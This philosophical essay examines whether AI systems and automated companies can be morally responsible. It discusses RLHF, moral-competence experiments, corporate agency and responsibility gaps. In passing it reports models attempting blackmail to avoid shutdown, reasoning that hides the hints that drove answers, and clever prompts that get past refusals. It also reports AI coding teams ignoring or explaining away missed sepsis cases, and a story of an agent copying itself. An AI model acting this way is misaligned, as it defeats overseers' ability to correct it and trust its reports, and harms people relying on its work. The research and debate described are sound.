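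In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models respond to reasons at all, and holds that statistical correlations govern their behaviour instead. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to us, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's words. In his view, the model does not treat them as its own commitments, and picking words at random from a list of likely ones does not make it their author.

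Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But a statistical description of a system at one level does not exclude reasons at another, just as a description of neurons does not exclude a person's reasons. He also says that developers do not use sampling in training, which is no longer generally true. Arbel and colleagues describe a stage in which models attempt mathematics and coding problems, receive rewards for correct answers, and learn to backtrack when an approach fails. The models therefore learn from the results of their own attempts as well as from human text. That does not prove that their words mean anything to them. But if borrowed meaning disqualifies an agent, the same objection applies to companies, because a vote by Gulf Oil's executives counts as the company's decision only because people treat the company's rules as making it one.

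### Does design excuse a machine?

Courtenage argues that a network agent that responds to reasons would still be excused if it did so only because its designers gave it the values it uses to weigh them. He compares two ways a schemer might interfere with a person. The schemer might block every option except those that harm a certain victim. Someone who wanted to harm the victim anyway could still be responsible for doing so. Or the schemer might secretly alter the person's beliefs and desires until they cannot conceive of doing anything else. This person does what they want and notices no constraint, but Courtenage thinks they are not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this second kind of interference covert nonconstraining control.

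Courtenage's argument about machines then has three steps:

1. Covert control over an agent's beliefs and desires excuses the agent.
2. Designers exercise this kind of control over artificial entities, because otherwise they could not be sure that the entities would serve their purpose.
3. Therefore, design excuses an artificial entity unless something offsets it.

In a company, the members' free choices offset manipulation. Courtenage thinks manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, so those choices need not offset it completely. A machine's users can change its design, but this does not offset the manipulation because they are not part of the machine, as members are part of a company. Rewriting its own code would not help either, because the machine would judge every change by the standards its designers gave it.

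If that last reply excused machines, it would excuse everyone, because children do not choose their first values and adults can revise theirs only by relying on values they already have. Courtenage recognises this kind of problem and cites Michael Garnett's view that people can be free enough to be responsible although others have influenced them, provided the influence stays below some threshold. He also concedes that the makers' influence on a machine might stay below such a threshold if its design were vague enough, for instance if they told it to make people happy and left it to learn how.

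Upbringing does differ from design in degree. Parents compete with teachers and friends, and most of them hope that their children will eventually think for themselves. A developer could build a thousand versions of a machine and keep the most obedient. But the second step of the argument fits a simple face-recognition program much better than a language model. Arbel and colleagues note that a model's objectives emerge from its training text, rewards, instructions and memories, which no human fully controls or observes. They compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, which may teach it that the bedroom is fine. Unlike Kane's manipulators, AI developers often don't produce exactly the desires they want.

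Oddly, this means that the less control developers have over a model's goals, the weaker the excuse that it was manipulated. Yet an agent that nobody has manipulated may still not be self-governing. A brain tumour that causes violent urges may excuse the patient, even though nobody designed it. Responsibility in both cases seems to depend on whether the agent can examine its urges and resist them for good reasons, wherever they came from.

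Company charters support the same conclusion. Imagine a housing trust whose founding deed fixes its purpose permanently, and which hires only people who share that purpose. If the trust leaves tenants in dangerous flats to save money, the deed is a poor excuse, because the trust could still choose its means and listen to complaints. If that is enough to make the trust responsible, a fixed goal should not by itself excuse a machine that can do the same. Courtenage could reply that the trust is responsible only because its staff are free, but he would then need to explain why their freedom matters when the deed leaves them so little say over the trust's purpose.

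### Can a system trained by optimisation follow norms?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma 2026) argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot be agents, however capable they become. The argument does not depend on consciousness or manipulation. According to Sarma, an agent governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute instead of trading them against other goods. It also needs a mechanism that interrupts it when it is about to cross one, without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. For example, a pilot stops trusting instruments that contradict each other, while an autopilot goes on computing the best course from bad data.

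In training on human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and a second model learns from the rankings to give every answer a single score. Developers then adjust the first model to raise its expected score. Sarma argues that a model trained this way will give up any norm for something that adds more to its score. If accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user adds 101, the model will sacrifice accuracy. On this view, training a model to refuse harmful requests only increases the number of points needed to outweigh refusal, which is why cleverly worded prompts can still get around it. Sarma attributes flattery, invented facts and made-up reasoning to the same flaw.

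The premise about training is broadly true of current models, since even the rewards for correct mathematics and code are numbers. But Sarma also claims that maximising an objective determines every step a deployed model takes, which is not how such models usually work. The model computes probabilities for the next word or word fragment and selects one, without using the scores that shaped it in training. Natural selection shaped human brains by something like a single measure, reproductive success, but nobody concludes that people would trade any principle for more children. Similarly, a training process that weighs everything on one scale could in principle produce a system that does not weigh everything that way.

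Models can also decline a task or abandon it halfway. Sarma considers this only a learned preference, because pressure can overcome it. But people also flatter, invent reasons and break their word under pressure. Sarma says that people have the alarm and fail to use it, but also that outsiders can show only that the alarm is absent, never that it is present. If failures prove that machines lack the alarm, it is hard to see why they don't prove that people lack it too.

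Both requirements are open to dispute. Utilitarians think that any duty can be outweighed, and a utilitarian who harmed someone after weighing everything would still be answerable for it. Sarma also means the requirements to cover institutions. A firm that only maximised profit would fail them, but one whose safety officer could stop a project no matter what the firm would lose might pass. An AI system with a separate monitor that can halt it looks much like the second firm. Sarma dismisses such monitors as outside management, but the monitor might be part of the AI system, just as the safety officer is part of the firm.

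### Moral competence in experiments

Experiments can partly settle whether a particular model responds to moral reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate what is morally relevant, from moral agency. Most of the experiments measure competence, which is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

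*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with members of the public. In the first experiment, 590 assessors judged pairs of answers to 12 published moral scenarios. Four models did better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that had less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Its 586 assessors judged three models worse than the public and none better.

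The statistical model behind the results gives each contestant a score, and a contestant whose score is higher by *β* has a 1/(1 + e^(−*β*)) chance of winning a comparison. GPT-4o's lead of 0.33 in the first experiment therefore means it would beat the human answer about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's deficit of 0.35 in the second means it would win about 41% of the time. The researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, so the assessors may not have been good at recognising expertise.

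These results bear mainly on List's moral agency condition, since an entity that overlooks what matters cannot judge its options well. One result bears on the knowledge condition. In both experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers were judged better than the public's at identifying further information that might be relevant, and an agent that notices what it doesn't know has better access to the facts it needs.

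Newer models look better at picking out what matters. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the originals. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The content of the lists mostly stayed the same, though the number of features often changed. The researchers acknowledge that a model that gave the same vague list every time would also look perfectly stable, but the lower scores for unrelated cases suggest that these models did not do that. Stability also does not show that the models picked the right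 features.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the task in MoReBench, an earlier test. MoReBench compared models' essays on moral dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should consider, and the essays scored poorly. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists of their own. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while their essays covered 68.2% to 71.9%. This is good evidence that models know many of the relevant considerations. It is weaker evidence of skill in using them, because LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, covered 86.2% with its checklists and only 53.5% with its essays.

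Models' moral verdicts seem less stable than the features they list when describing a case. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30% with irrelevant emotional context, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues (2026) used the same emotional stories and found that the features models listed stayed largely the same. The two findings are compatible, because a model could notice the same considerations each time but weigh them differently. That would be a serious weakness in a responsible agent because, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model's decisions would be sensitive to something other than the reasons it recognizes when describing a case.

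### Stated reasons and stable goals

A responsible agent should also be able to say why it acted, especially if responsibility is answerability, as Smith holds. Sarma cites an earlier finding by Turpin and colleagues that models often gave plausible reasoning for answers that came from a bias in the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, tested newer models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

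In another, more encouraging 2025 study, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices, such as between flats, according to randomly generated preferences. The models could then report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each attribute. So models have some access to what drives their decisions, even if their explanations often leave it out.

This evidence bears on moral agency, which requires that an agent's judgment guide its actions. If a model writes that it must respect the contractor's privacy and then connects for an unrelated reason, its stated judgment did not guide what it did. People and companies also misreport their motives. But a company's minutes can record the vote that produced its decision, while a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its action.

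Stable goals matter for control because a goal that vanished whenever the surroundings changed could hardly explain what an agent did. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then put them under competing pressures. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. A model with stable goals may still disobey people. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A model that did this consistently would have dangerous goals, but it might have more of the control that responsibility requires than a model whose goals kept changing.

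### Which AI system would be responsible?

The network agent was a simplified version of a story by Arbel and colleagues. In the full story, the assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of smaller agents to probe the routers. When investigators arrive three months later, the smaller agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version number of the agent that approved the connection.

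Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI system's act to a human being, from thick identity, which sorts AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Blaming the homeowner or a developer requires only thin identity. Blaming an AI system requires thick identity, and there are several candidates for what to blame:

| Candidate | What it contributes | The difficulty |
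|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers fixed in training | General dispositions and moral knowledge | They do nothing until someone runs them, and thousands of unrelated tasks share them |
| The running copy | The facts of the case and the decision | It may disappear when the task ends |
| The persona, the character a model presents | Recognisable values and a way of speaking | Different weights can produce the same persona, and the same weights can produce many |
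| The deployed product, with its instructions, memory and tools | All of these, working together over time | Its provider can replace any part of it |

List says that the bearer of free will is the whole AI system, not the computer that runs it, just as a person has free will and a brain does not. This rules out the hardware and counts against the weights on their own, but it leaves open whether the bearer is a running copy or a deployed product. The product seems the best candidate, because one entity must meet all three conditions for responsibility. The weights contain no facts about the contractor's router, and a copy that has disappeared cannot answer for anything. If so, the experiments in Kilov and colleagues' 2026 study have a further limit, because they used models without special instructions or access to outside documents, and the same model could behave differently inside a product.

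A firm also survives the replacement of its parts, a point French made about staff. It keeps its property, records and commitments, and it normally makes such changes through its own procedures. An AI provider, by contrast, can replace a product's model overnight, and the product plays no part in the decision. Splitting a firm in two takes time and leaves records, whereas an AI agent can copy itself in the middle of a task. Both copies would then have a memory of making the same decision, and each would have an equal claim to be the one that made it.

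Arbel and colleagues propose adopting the firm's solution by having AI systems run companies that humans own. Every official act would carry a digital certificate identifying the company. The systems in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Over time, each company would come to act on a coherent set of goals. This prediction assumes that AI managers care about the future and can tell which other systems share their goals. Telling this would be difficult if models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. Even if the proposal succeeded, the lasting agent would still be a company, staffed by AI systems.

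## What happens to a company's responsibility when AI systems do its work?

Companies have begun to replace staff with AI systems. Fortune (2025) described a healthcare company where three people overseeing AI agents had replaced ten software engineers. A company that continued this way would keep its name, policies and customers but gradually lose the people its moral sense may depend on.

### Replacing a lender's staff

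Suppose a lender sells short-term loans to people it has good reason to think cannot repay them, because it profits from their late fees. Suppose also that, while humans staff it, the lender is responsible for the debt it traps people in. It then replaces its people with AI systems one at a time, starting with the clerks who collect payslips, then the loan officers, then the compliance staff, who can suspend a product, and finally the directors, who set the policy. The lender's policies, procedures and decisions stay the same throughout. When, if ever, does it stop being responsible?

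A functionalist will say that replacing a person with a machine does not in itself change a company's responsibility. Hess's bank kept its lending process when it replaced every loan officer with another person, and the functionalist asks whether the process still responds to reasons after a machine takes over. Identical decisions are not enough to show that it does, because a loan officer who would refuse to apply a shameful new rule and a system that would apply any rule make the same decisions until such a rule arrives. The functionalist therefore has to ask what each system would have done in other circumstances, such as after a borrower's complaint. If nothing could lead the new compliance system to suspend a product, the lender may lose its responsibility when that system takes over.

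If each replacement makes the lender slightly less responsive, its responsibility may fade without ending at any particular step, just as a man can go bald even though losing one hair never makes him bald. So even if no single replacement makes a difference, the functionalist should not conclude that all of them together make none.

Individualists hold that only human beings bear moral responsibility, so in their view the lender never had any, but the people around it still do. Bhargava and Velasquez deny that a bad outcome creates a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear, so when a loan officer leaves, her share of the blame need not pass to whoever remains. The directors are to blame for what they did, such as keeping the policy or installing a system they knew would apply it.

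The directors might automate the lender so that nobody is left to blame. Pettit similarly worries that people will incorporate to do harm for which none of them is fully responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that people who set up an organisation for a bad purpose are responsible for doing so. This answer also covers directors who automate in bad faith, but not those who automate carelessly or could not have known what the systems would do.

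Defenders of the consciousness requirement have two options. If the responsible agent must itself have experiences, then a lender that has none was never responsible, and replacing its staff with AI systems doesn't change that. If it is enough for some of the lender's members to have experiences, as the objection about borrowed feelings suggests, then the lender stops being responsible when its last human member leaves, if not sooner. But it would be strange if a human cleaner could keep an otherwise automated lender responsible for its loans, so anyone who takes this second option has to say which people matter and what they must be able to do.

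### Can a mixed group be blameworthy?

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox gives the most direct answer in his 2024 blog post *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, which is about groups that have both human and AI agents as members. We don't think a dog is guilty when it dirties the carpet, because dogs cannot grasp moral matters. Storrs-Fox thinks that a company made up of people can grasp them through its members, but that AI systems, at least for now, cannot. In his view, a company that takes on AI members can still grasp moral matters as long as some of its human members can supply that understanding.

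That is not enough to make it culpable for everything it does. According to Storrs-Fox, an agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that action. A mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in producing the action. The cleaner has no part in any loan, so the cleaner's presence does not make the group culpable for its loans. It also follows that a badly structured mixed group may often not be culpable, however terrible its actions.

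The post does not specify which roles humans must fill, and the lender example shows why they are hard to specify. Suppose one remaining employee must approve 2,000 loans in an eight-hour day. She has about 14 seconds for each, so the lender can hardly apply her moral grasp to any of them. The directors may never see an application, but they can think for weeks about whether to sell such loans at all. If we apply Storrs-Fox's condition to each action separately, the lender could be blameworthy for the policy and for the thousands of refusals and debts that predictably follow from it, but not for one bizarre decision that a system made and nobody was in a position to check. As people left, the lender would be responsible for fewer of its actions.

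Replacing the directors may also matter most. De Haan (2023) argues in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* that a group can have duties only if it has a certain kind of control over updating its goals. Organised groups may have this control, but groups that merely share a purpose do not. The lender's loan officers apply its goals, and its directors revise them. Replacing the officers could therefore leave the lender's control over its goals intact.

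Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to blame the people in a mixed group as a group of their own, because they may not form an agent. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, don't form an agent, because they have no goals or actions apart from the company's. They would not become one if AI systems took over all the right-handed employees' jobs. This argument is convincing for a compliance officer and a clerk who deal only with the systems around them, but less convincing for a board of three directors who meet, vote and keep minutes, since they have their own decision procedure.

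The systems might also not be members at all. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat some AI as an extension of the person who uses it. Such AI can broaden what she can do as a moral agent, or undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility. Either could happen to the employee with 14 seconds per loan. A system that picked out the twenty most worrying applications would help her judge them, whereas one that only recommended "approve" might leave her little room for judgment.

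Storrs-Fox concludes that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups, so that the group can answer for what they do. But by his own condition, membership is not enough. If nobody at a bank can stop or correct its trading program, the bank is no more able to answer for what the program does than if the program acted alone.

### A company with no people

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes three kinds of moral agent: flesh-and-blood agents, institutional agents such as states and companies, and synthetic agents, meaning machines that would be responsible in their own right. All of them must be able to deliberate, reflect on their reasons and act on the result. Institutions do this through procedures that can commit them to policies their members do not share and let them review those policies later. Neither institutions nor machines are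 moral patients on this view, but institutions are partly made up of people who are, and that limits how we may treat institutions.

Erskine thinks synthetic moral agents do not yet exist. To become one, a machine would need "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the code it was given. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that finds, tracks and fires at targets without human help, is autonomous only in a much weaker sense. Erskine warns of "misplaced responsibility" when people treat such machines as moral agents. A lender whose directors blamed its software for a policy they had chosen would be exploiting this mistake.

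The fully automated lender does not neatly fit any of these categories. It has an institution's rules and procedures but not the people whom Erskine counts as part of an institution. Perhaps it could still be reflexive as a whole. If one system investigated complaints, another proposed changes and a third could adopt them, the lender could revise its rules even if no system could revise its own code. But this would be a moral review only if something in the lender judged the loans to be wrong. With no people in the lender, the question is again whether machines can make that judgment.

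Someone who thinks companies were always a kind of AI may find this less troubling. List suggested that they were, and Hess gave a keynote titled "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology" at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*. If organisational structure is a form of AI, the lender was partly artificial before it bought any software. Even so, it would now have to look outside the company for the empathy its staff used to provide.

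### Can we divide responsibility between people and machines?

Instead of asking about the lender as a whole, we might try to give each person and each system a share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which this is sometimes impossible. They require that any division satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent has a share only if it made a causal contribution to the outcome.
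- Foreseeability: an agent's share cannot exceed the probability it could assign to the outcome, given what it knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. For example, a system recommends loans, an officer corrects it, and it adapts to her corrections. Each AI agent has a "compound autonomy", the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The model treats an AI agent's behaviour as a mixture of following humans and acting on its own policy. It also assumes that the feedback settles into a single stable pattern, and that agents can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if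 they affect it.

Let *a* be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of agents in the smallest loop. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the agents in the loop, so by attributability only they can have a share.
2. Because the AI agents are partly unpredictable, no agent in the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.
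3. By foreseeability, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, which violates completeness.

In one of the paper's examples, a trading firm has a smallest loop of three and a lowest autonomy of 0.621. The agents' shares can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, so all of the responsibility can be divided among them. If the autonomy rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that better audits cannot fix this unless they make the agents less autonomous. They also tested the result on 3,000 simulated collectives, but they recognise that this checks the model's internal consistency rather than its fit to real organisations.

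The theorem depends on its axioms, and the foreseeability axiom is implausible. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He can foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so if the stranger dies, the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth and nobody is responsible for the rest. That is clearly wrong, and the problem arises even though no AI is involved. As List's knowledge condition says, responsibility requires access to the facts one needs to judge the risk. Someone who knows that a risk is too high can be fully to blame for the harm that results.

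Completeness, the assumption that shares of blame add up to 1, is also doubtful. If two thieves carry off a safe that neither could lift alone, each can be fully to blame for the theft. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to joint and several liability, but that rule lets a court hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, which suggests that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided. Blame can also total less than 1, since, as Bhargava and Velasquez point out, a bad event may be nobody's fault.

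The second step of the proof also has a gap. It wrongly infers that an agent with little information about what the others will do must assign the outcome a low probability. A manager may be unable to predict which borrowers an AI system will ruin and still be almost certain that it will ruin some.

Even if we accepted all the axioms, the theorem would not undermine the lender's own responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if only the collective needs to have contributed to the outcome. This is close to List's view that a group's responsibility is not reducible to that of its members. But if the members' shares did not add up to full responsibility, that would not show that the lender is fit to bear the rest. The theorem also applies only to loops that include a human being. Once the lender had replaced its last employee, the proof would no longer rule out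 dividing all the responsibility among machines, whether or not those machines were moral agents.

### Does structure still work without people?

The defenders of corporate responsibility rely heavily on a company's structure, such as the internal reporting that failed at Rio Tinto. Does structure still matter when all the company's members are AI systems?

In an experiment reported in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project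 manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model as the manager. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

Teams of AI agents usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

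Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help when others are present. They used another model to check the agents' transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. When they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

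The researchers then changed the team's structure. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated improvement over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis | Share of sepsis gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing | Gain on recommender |
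|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, a safety lead alone brought the average team up to the level of a single agent. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. On the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference, and diffusion of responsibility explained little of the gap. On consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

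The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the improvements are good evidence that structure affects conduct, at least for Claude models. The percentages in the third column are weaker evidence, since nobody randomly assigned which teams tested their programs. Still, the same model behaved very differently depending on how the work was organised. This supports the idea that a group's conduct can depend on its structure as well as its members, even when those members are machines. It also complicates the replacement case, because a lender that gave each system one narrow task might find that its decisions changed even if every system did its task well.

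None of this shows that the agents were blameworthy. "Diffusion of responsibility" here describes a pattern of behaviour in which agents that would fix a problem when working alone leave it unfixed in a team. The coders who kept to their own modules were arguably following instructions, and so was the safety lead who looked beyond those modules. If a building stays warmer with one thermostat than with eight that each control a single radiator, we don't call the eight negligent. To blame the agents, we would need evidence that they could judge that missing those patients was wrong and act on that judgment. The people who decide how to organise such a team are easier to blame, especially if they leave out a safety lead knowing that one would help.

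## Can AI cause harms for which nobody is fully responsible?

If managers leave a safety lead out of a team of AI agents, knowing that one would prevent harm, we can blame the managers. It is harder to assign blame when everyone takes reasonable care and a system still does something terrible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias drew attention to this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but a machine that learns can behave in ways that nobody programmed. In a passage that List quotes, Matthias argued that the manufacturer or operator of such a machine is "in principle not capable of predicting" what it will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. He thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could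 not bridge.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that the more autonomous these weapons become, the less we can properly blame their designers, or the people who ordered their use, when one attacks civilians. He also thought we cannot hold the weapon responsible, because we cannot punish it. An army could decide that the officer who sends a weapon into battle will answer for whatever it does, but then officers will sometimes take the whole blame for acts they could not control. Sparrow concluded that for the foreseeable future, using these weapons is unfair either to the officer or to the people the weapons might kill.

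Both arguments make it too easy to excuse people. List denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators, and he seems right. A zookeeper who lets a tiger loose in a shopping centre cannot predict whom it will attack, but that hardly excuses her. Similarly, an officer may have no control over which people a weapon attacks, but he decides whether to send it. If he knows that it often mistakes farmers for soldiers, he is to blame for sending it. There are therefore fewer difficult cases than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. They are those in which people could not reasonably have known about a danger, or knew about it and were right to accept it because it was so small.

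### When does a gap exist?

Johannes Himmelreich proposed a definition in 2019, which List adopts with slight changes of wording. A responsibility gap exists when:

1. A "merely minimal agent" does something, X.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for X.
3. If a normal human being had done X, that person would have been responsible for it.

Suppose a hospital robot that fills prescriptions kills a patient by giving ten times the right dose, after careful testing and years of faultless work. The robot represents the prescriptions and aims to fill them, but it cannot judge anything right or wrong, so it is a merely minimal agent. The hospital and the manufacturer took reasonable care, so nobody else is fully responsible. A nurse who gave that dose would normally have been negligent. The case therefore meets all three conditions. If the patient had died of a rare allergy that no nurse could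 have known about, a nurse who gave the drug would not have been negligent, so the third condition would fail and the death would be an ordinary accident.

The first condition excludes hurricanes. Without it, every destructive storm would leave a responsibility gap, because a person who destroyed a town would be responsible for doing so. But a hurricane has no goals and does not act. List thinks this difference matters because harms done by companies and AI systems can come from intentional actions, while harms done by natural disasters normally do not.

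It is less clear why missing blame should be a problem when a harm has an intentional source. Himmelreich acknowledges that his definition also covers animals. If a bear kills a hiker and the park's rangers did nothing wrong, all three conditions hold, since a person who killed the hiker would be a murderer. Yet few people would think somebody still has to bear a murderer's blame. List sets animals aside and grants that some gaps are less worrying than others, but he still needs to explain why gaps left by machines are worse than those left by animals.

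One explanation is that we gave machines jobs that people used to do. Nobody ever had to account for what the bear did, but before the hospital bought its robot, the patient's family could have asked a nurse to account for the dose. On this view, the hospital has taken that option away from its patients, even if it had good reasons.

### Why a gap does not make the machine responsible

List warns against inferring that an entity, such as a robot, is responsible merely because calling it responsible would avoid a responsibility gap. If a hurricane causes enormous damage and people bear little responsibility for it, nobody concludes that the hurricane must bear the rest. Being an agent of some minimal kind is not enough either, because a bear is such an agent and we do not blame bears for the harm they cause.

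The definition gives a further reason, which depends on what "merely minimal agent" means. If it means an agent that is not fit to be held responsible, then anyone who says there is a gap has already said that the machine is not responsible, and cannot then conclude that it is. The phrase could also mean an agent that people do not currently treat as responsible. List seems to have this meaning in mind when he suggests that treating the company behind the *Herald of Free Enterprise* as responsible might have avoided a gap. But then the gap is only a fact about our practice, and we would still have to examine the company or the machine to find out whether that practice is mistaken.

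So a responsibility gap gives us at most a reason to check whether the AI is responsible. If investigators found that the hospital robot could judge that an overdose was wrong, had the patient's records and could have chosen otherwise, they would have evidence that it was responsible, whether or not a grossly careless manufacturer was also to blame.

### Enacting, authorising and designing

People can share responsibility for what an AI system does in the same three ways as for what a company does. List holds that they are responsible only to the extent that they played one of these roles:

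- Enacting: they operated the system knowingly and willingly, and nobody forced them to. A pharmacist who started the robot that morning might have this role.
- Authorising: they allowed its use as its owner, its provider or a regulator. The hospital that approved the robot has this role.
- Designing: they created the system, manufactured it, wrote its software or set the policies behind it.

Anyone in these roles has a duty to take care before the system starts work, and may also have to answer for harm afterwards. But List argues that their combined responsibility is not guaranteed to match what we would have attributed to a person who did the same thing. This is because we judge each person by what they did and what they could have known. In the hospital case, an engineer who skipped a test is to blame for that, and the blame may be serious if the test was important, but an engineer who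 ran every reasonable test is not to blame at all, however badly the robot later behaves.

We can make this argument by comparing people one at a time. If the pharmacist, everyone at the hospital and everyone at the manufacturer are each less responsible for the overdose than a negligent nurse would have been, then nobody else is fully responsible for it. We don't need to add up shares of blame, which would go wrong in cases like that of the two thieves and their safe.

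List sometimes says instead that human responsibility may fail to do justice to the amount of harm, but the amount of harm is a poor measure of how much blame is due. Someone who trips over a hidden cable and smashes a priceless vase deserves no blame, while someone who shoots at a stranger and misses deserves a great deal despite having done no damage. Himmelreich's third condition avoids this mistake because it depends on what a human agent would have been responsible for.

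### Other things that can go missing

Blame is not the only thing a victim might want. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four problems that AI can create or make worse:

- A culpability gap: nobody is blameworthy for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap: people cannot explain what they did with the help of a system, perhaps not even to themselves. For example, a doctor follows a program's advice without knowing what the advice was based on.
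- A public accountability gap: citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. A benefits office might be unable to say why its software stopped somebody's payments.
- An active responsibility gap: the people who build or use a system are not aware of their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

Himmelreich's definition fits the first of these best. The accountability gaps can exist even when the decision was correct, because a patient can reasonably ask for reasons before taking a drug that turns out to work. These gaps would matter most to someone who agrees with Smith that being responsible consists in being open to a demand for justification. An active responsibility gap is about the future, and it can lead to harm without leaving a culpability gap. An engineer who never bothers to find out who is checking a robot leaves a gap in active responsibility,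 but if the robot then kills someone, the engineer may well be to blame.

The remedies differ too. Software that recorded the robot's reasons could help the hospital explain the overdose to the family, but if everyone had been careful, there would still be nobody to blame.

### Is any blame really missing?

Some philosophers think the problem is an illusion. Bhargava and Velasquez criticize List and Pettit's earlier work on companies. Pettit wrote of a likely "shortfall" in the responsibility of the people who enact a group's decisions, and List and Pettit worried that if we never hold companies responsible, some "responsible actions" will go undetected. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that agents, not actions, are responsible. More importantly, they say the notion of a shortfall is confused, because a bad event does not generate a particular amount of responsibility that we must then distribute.

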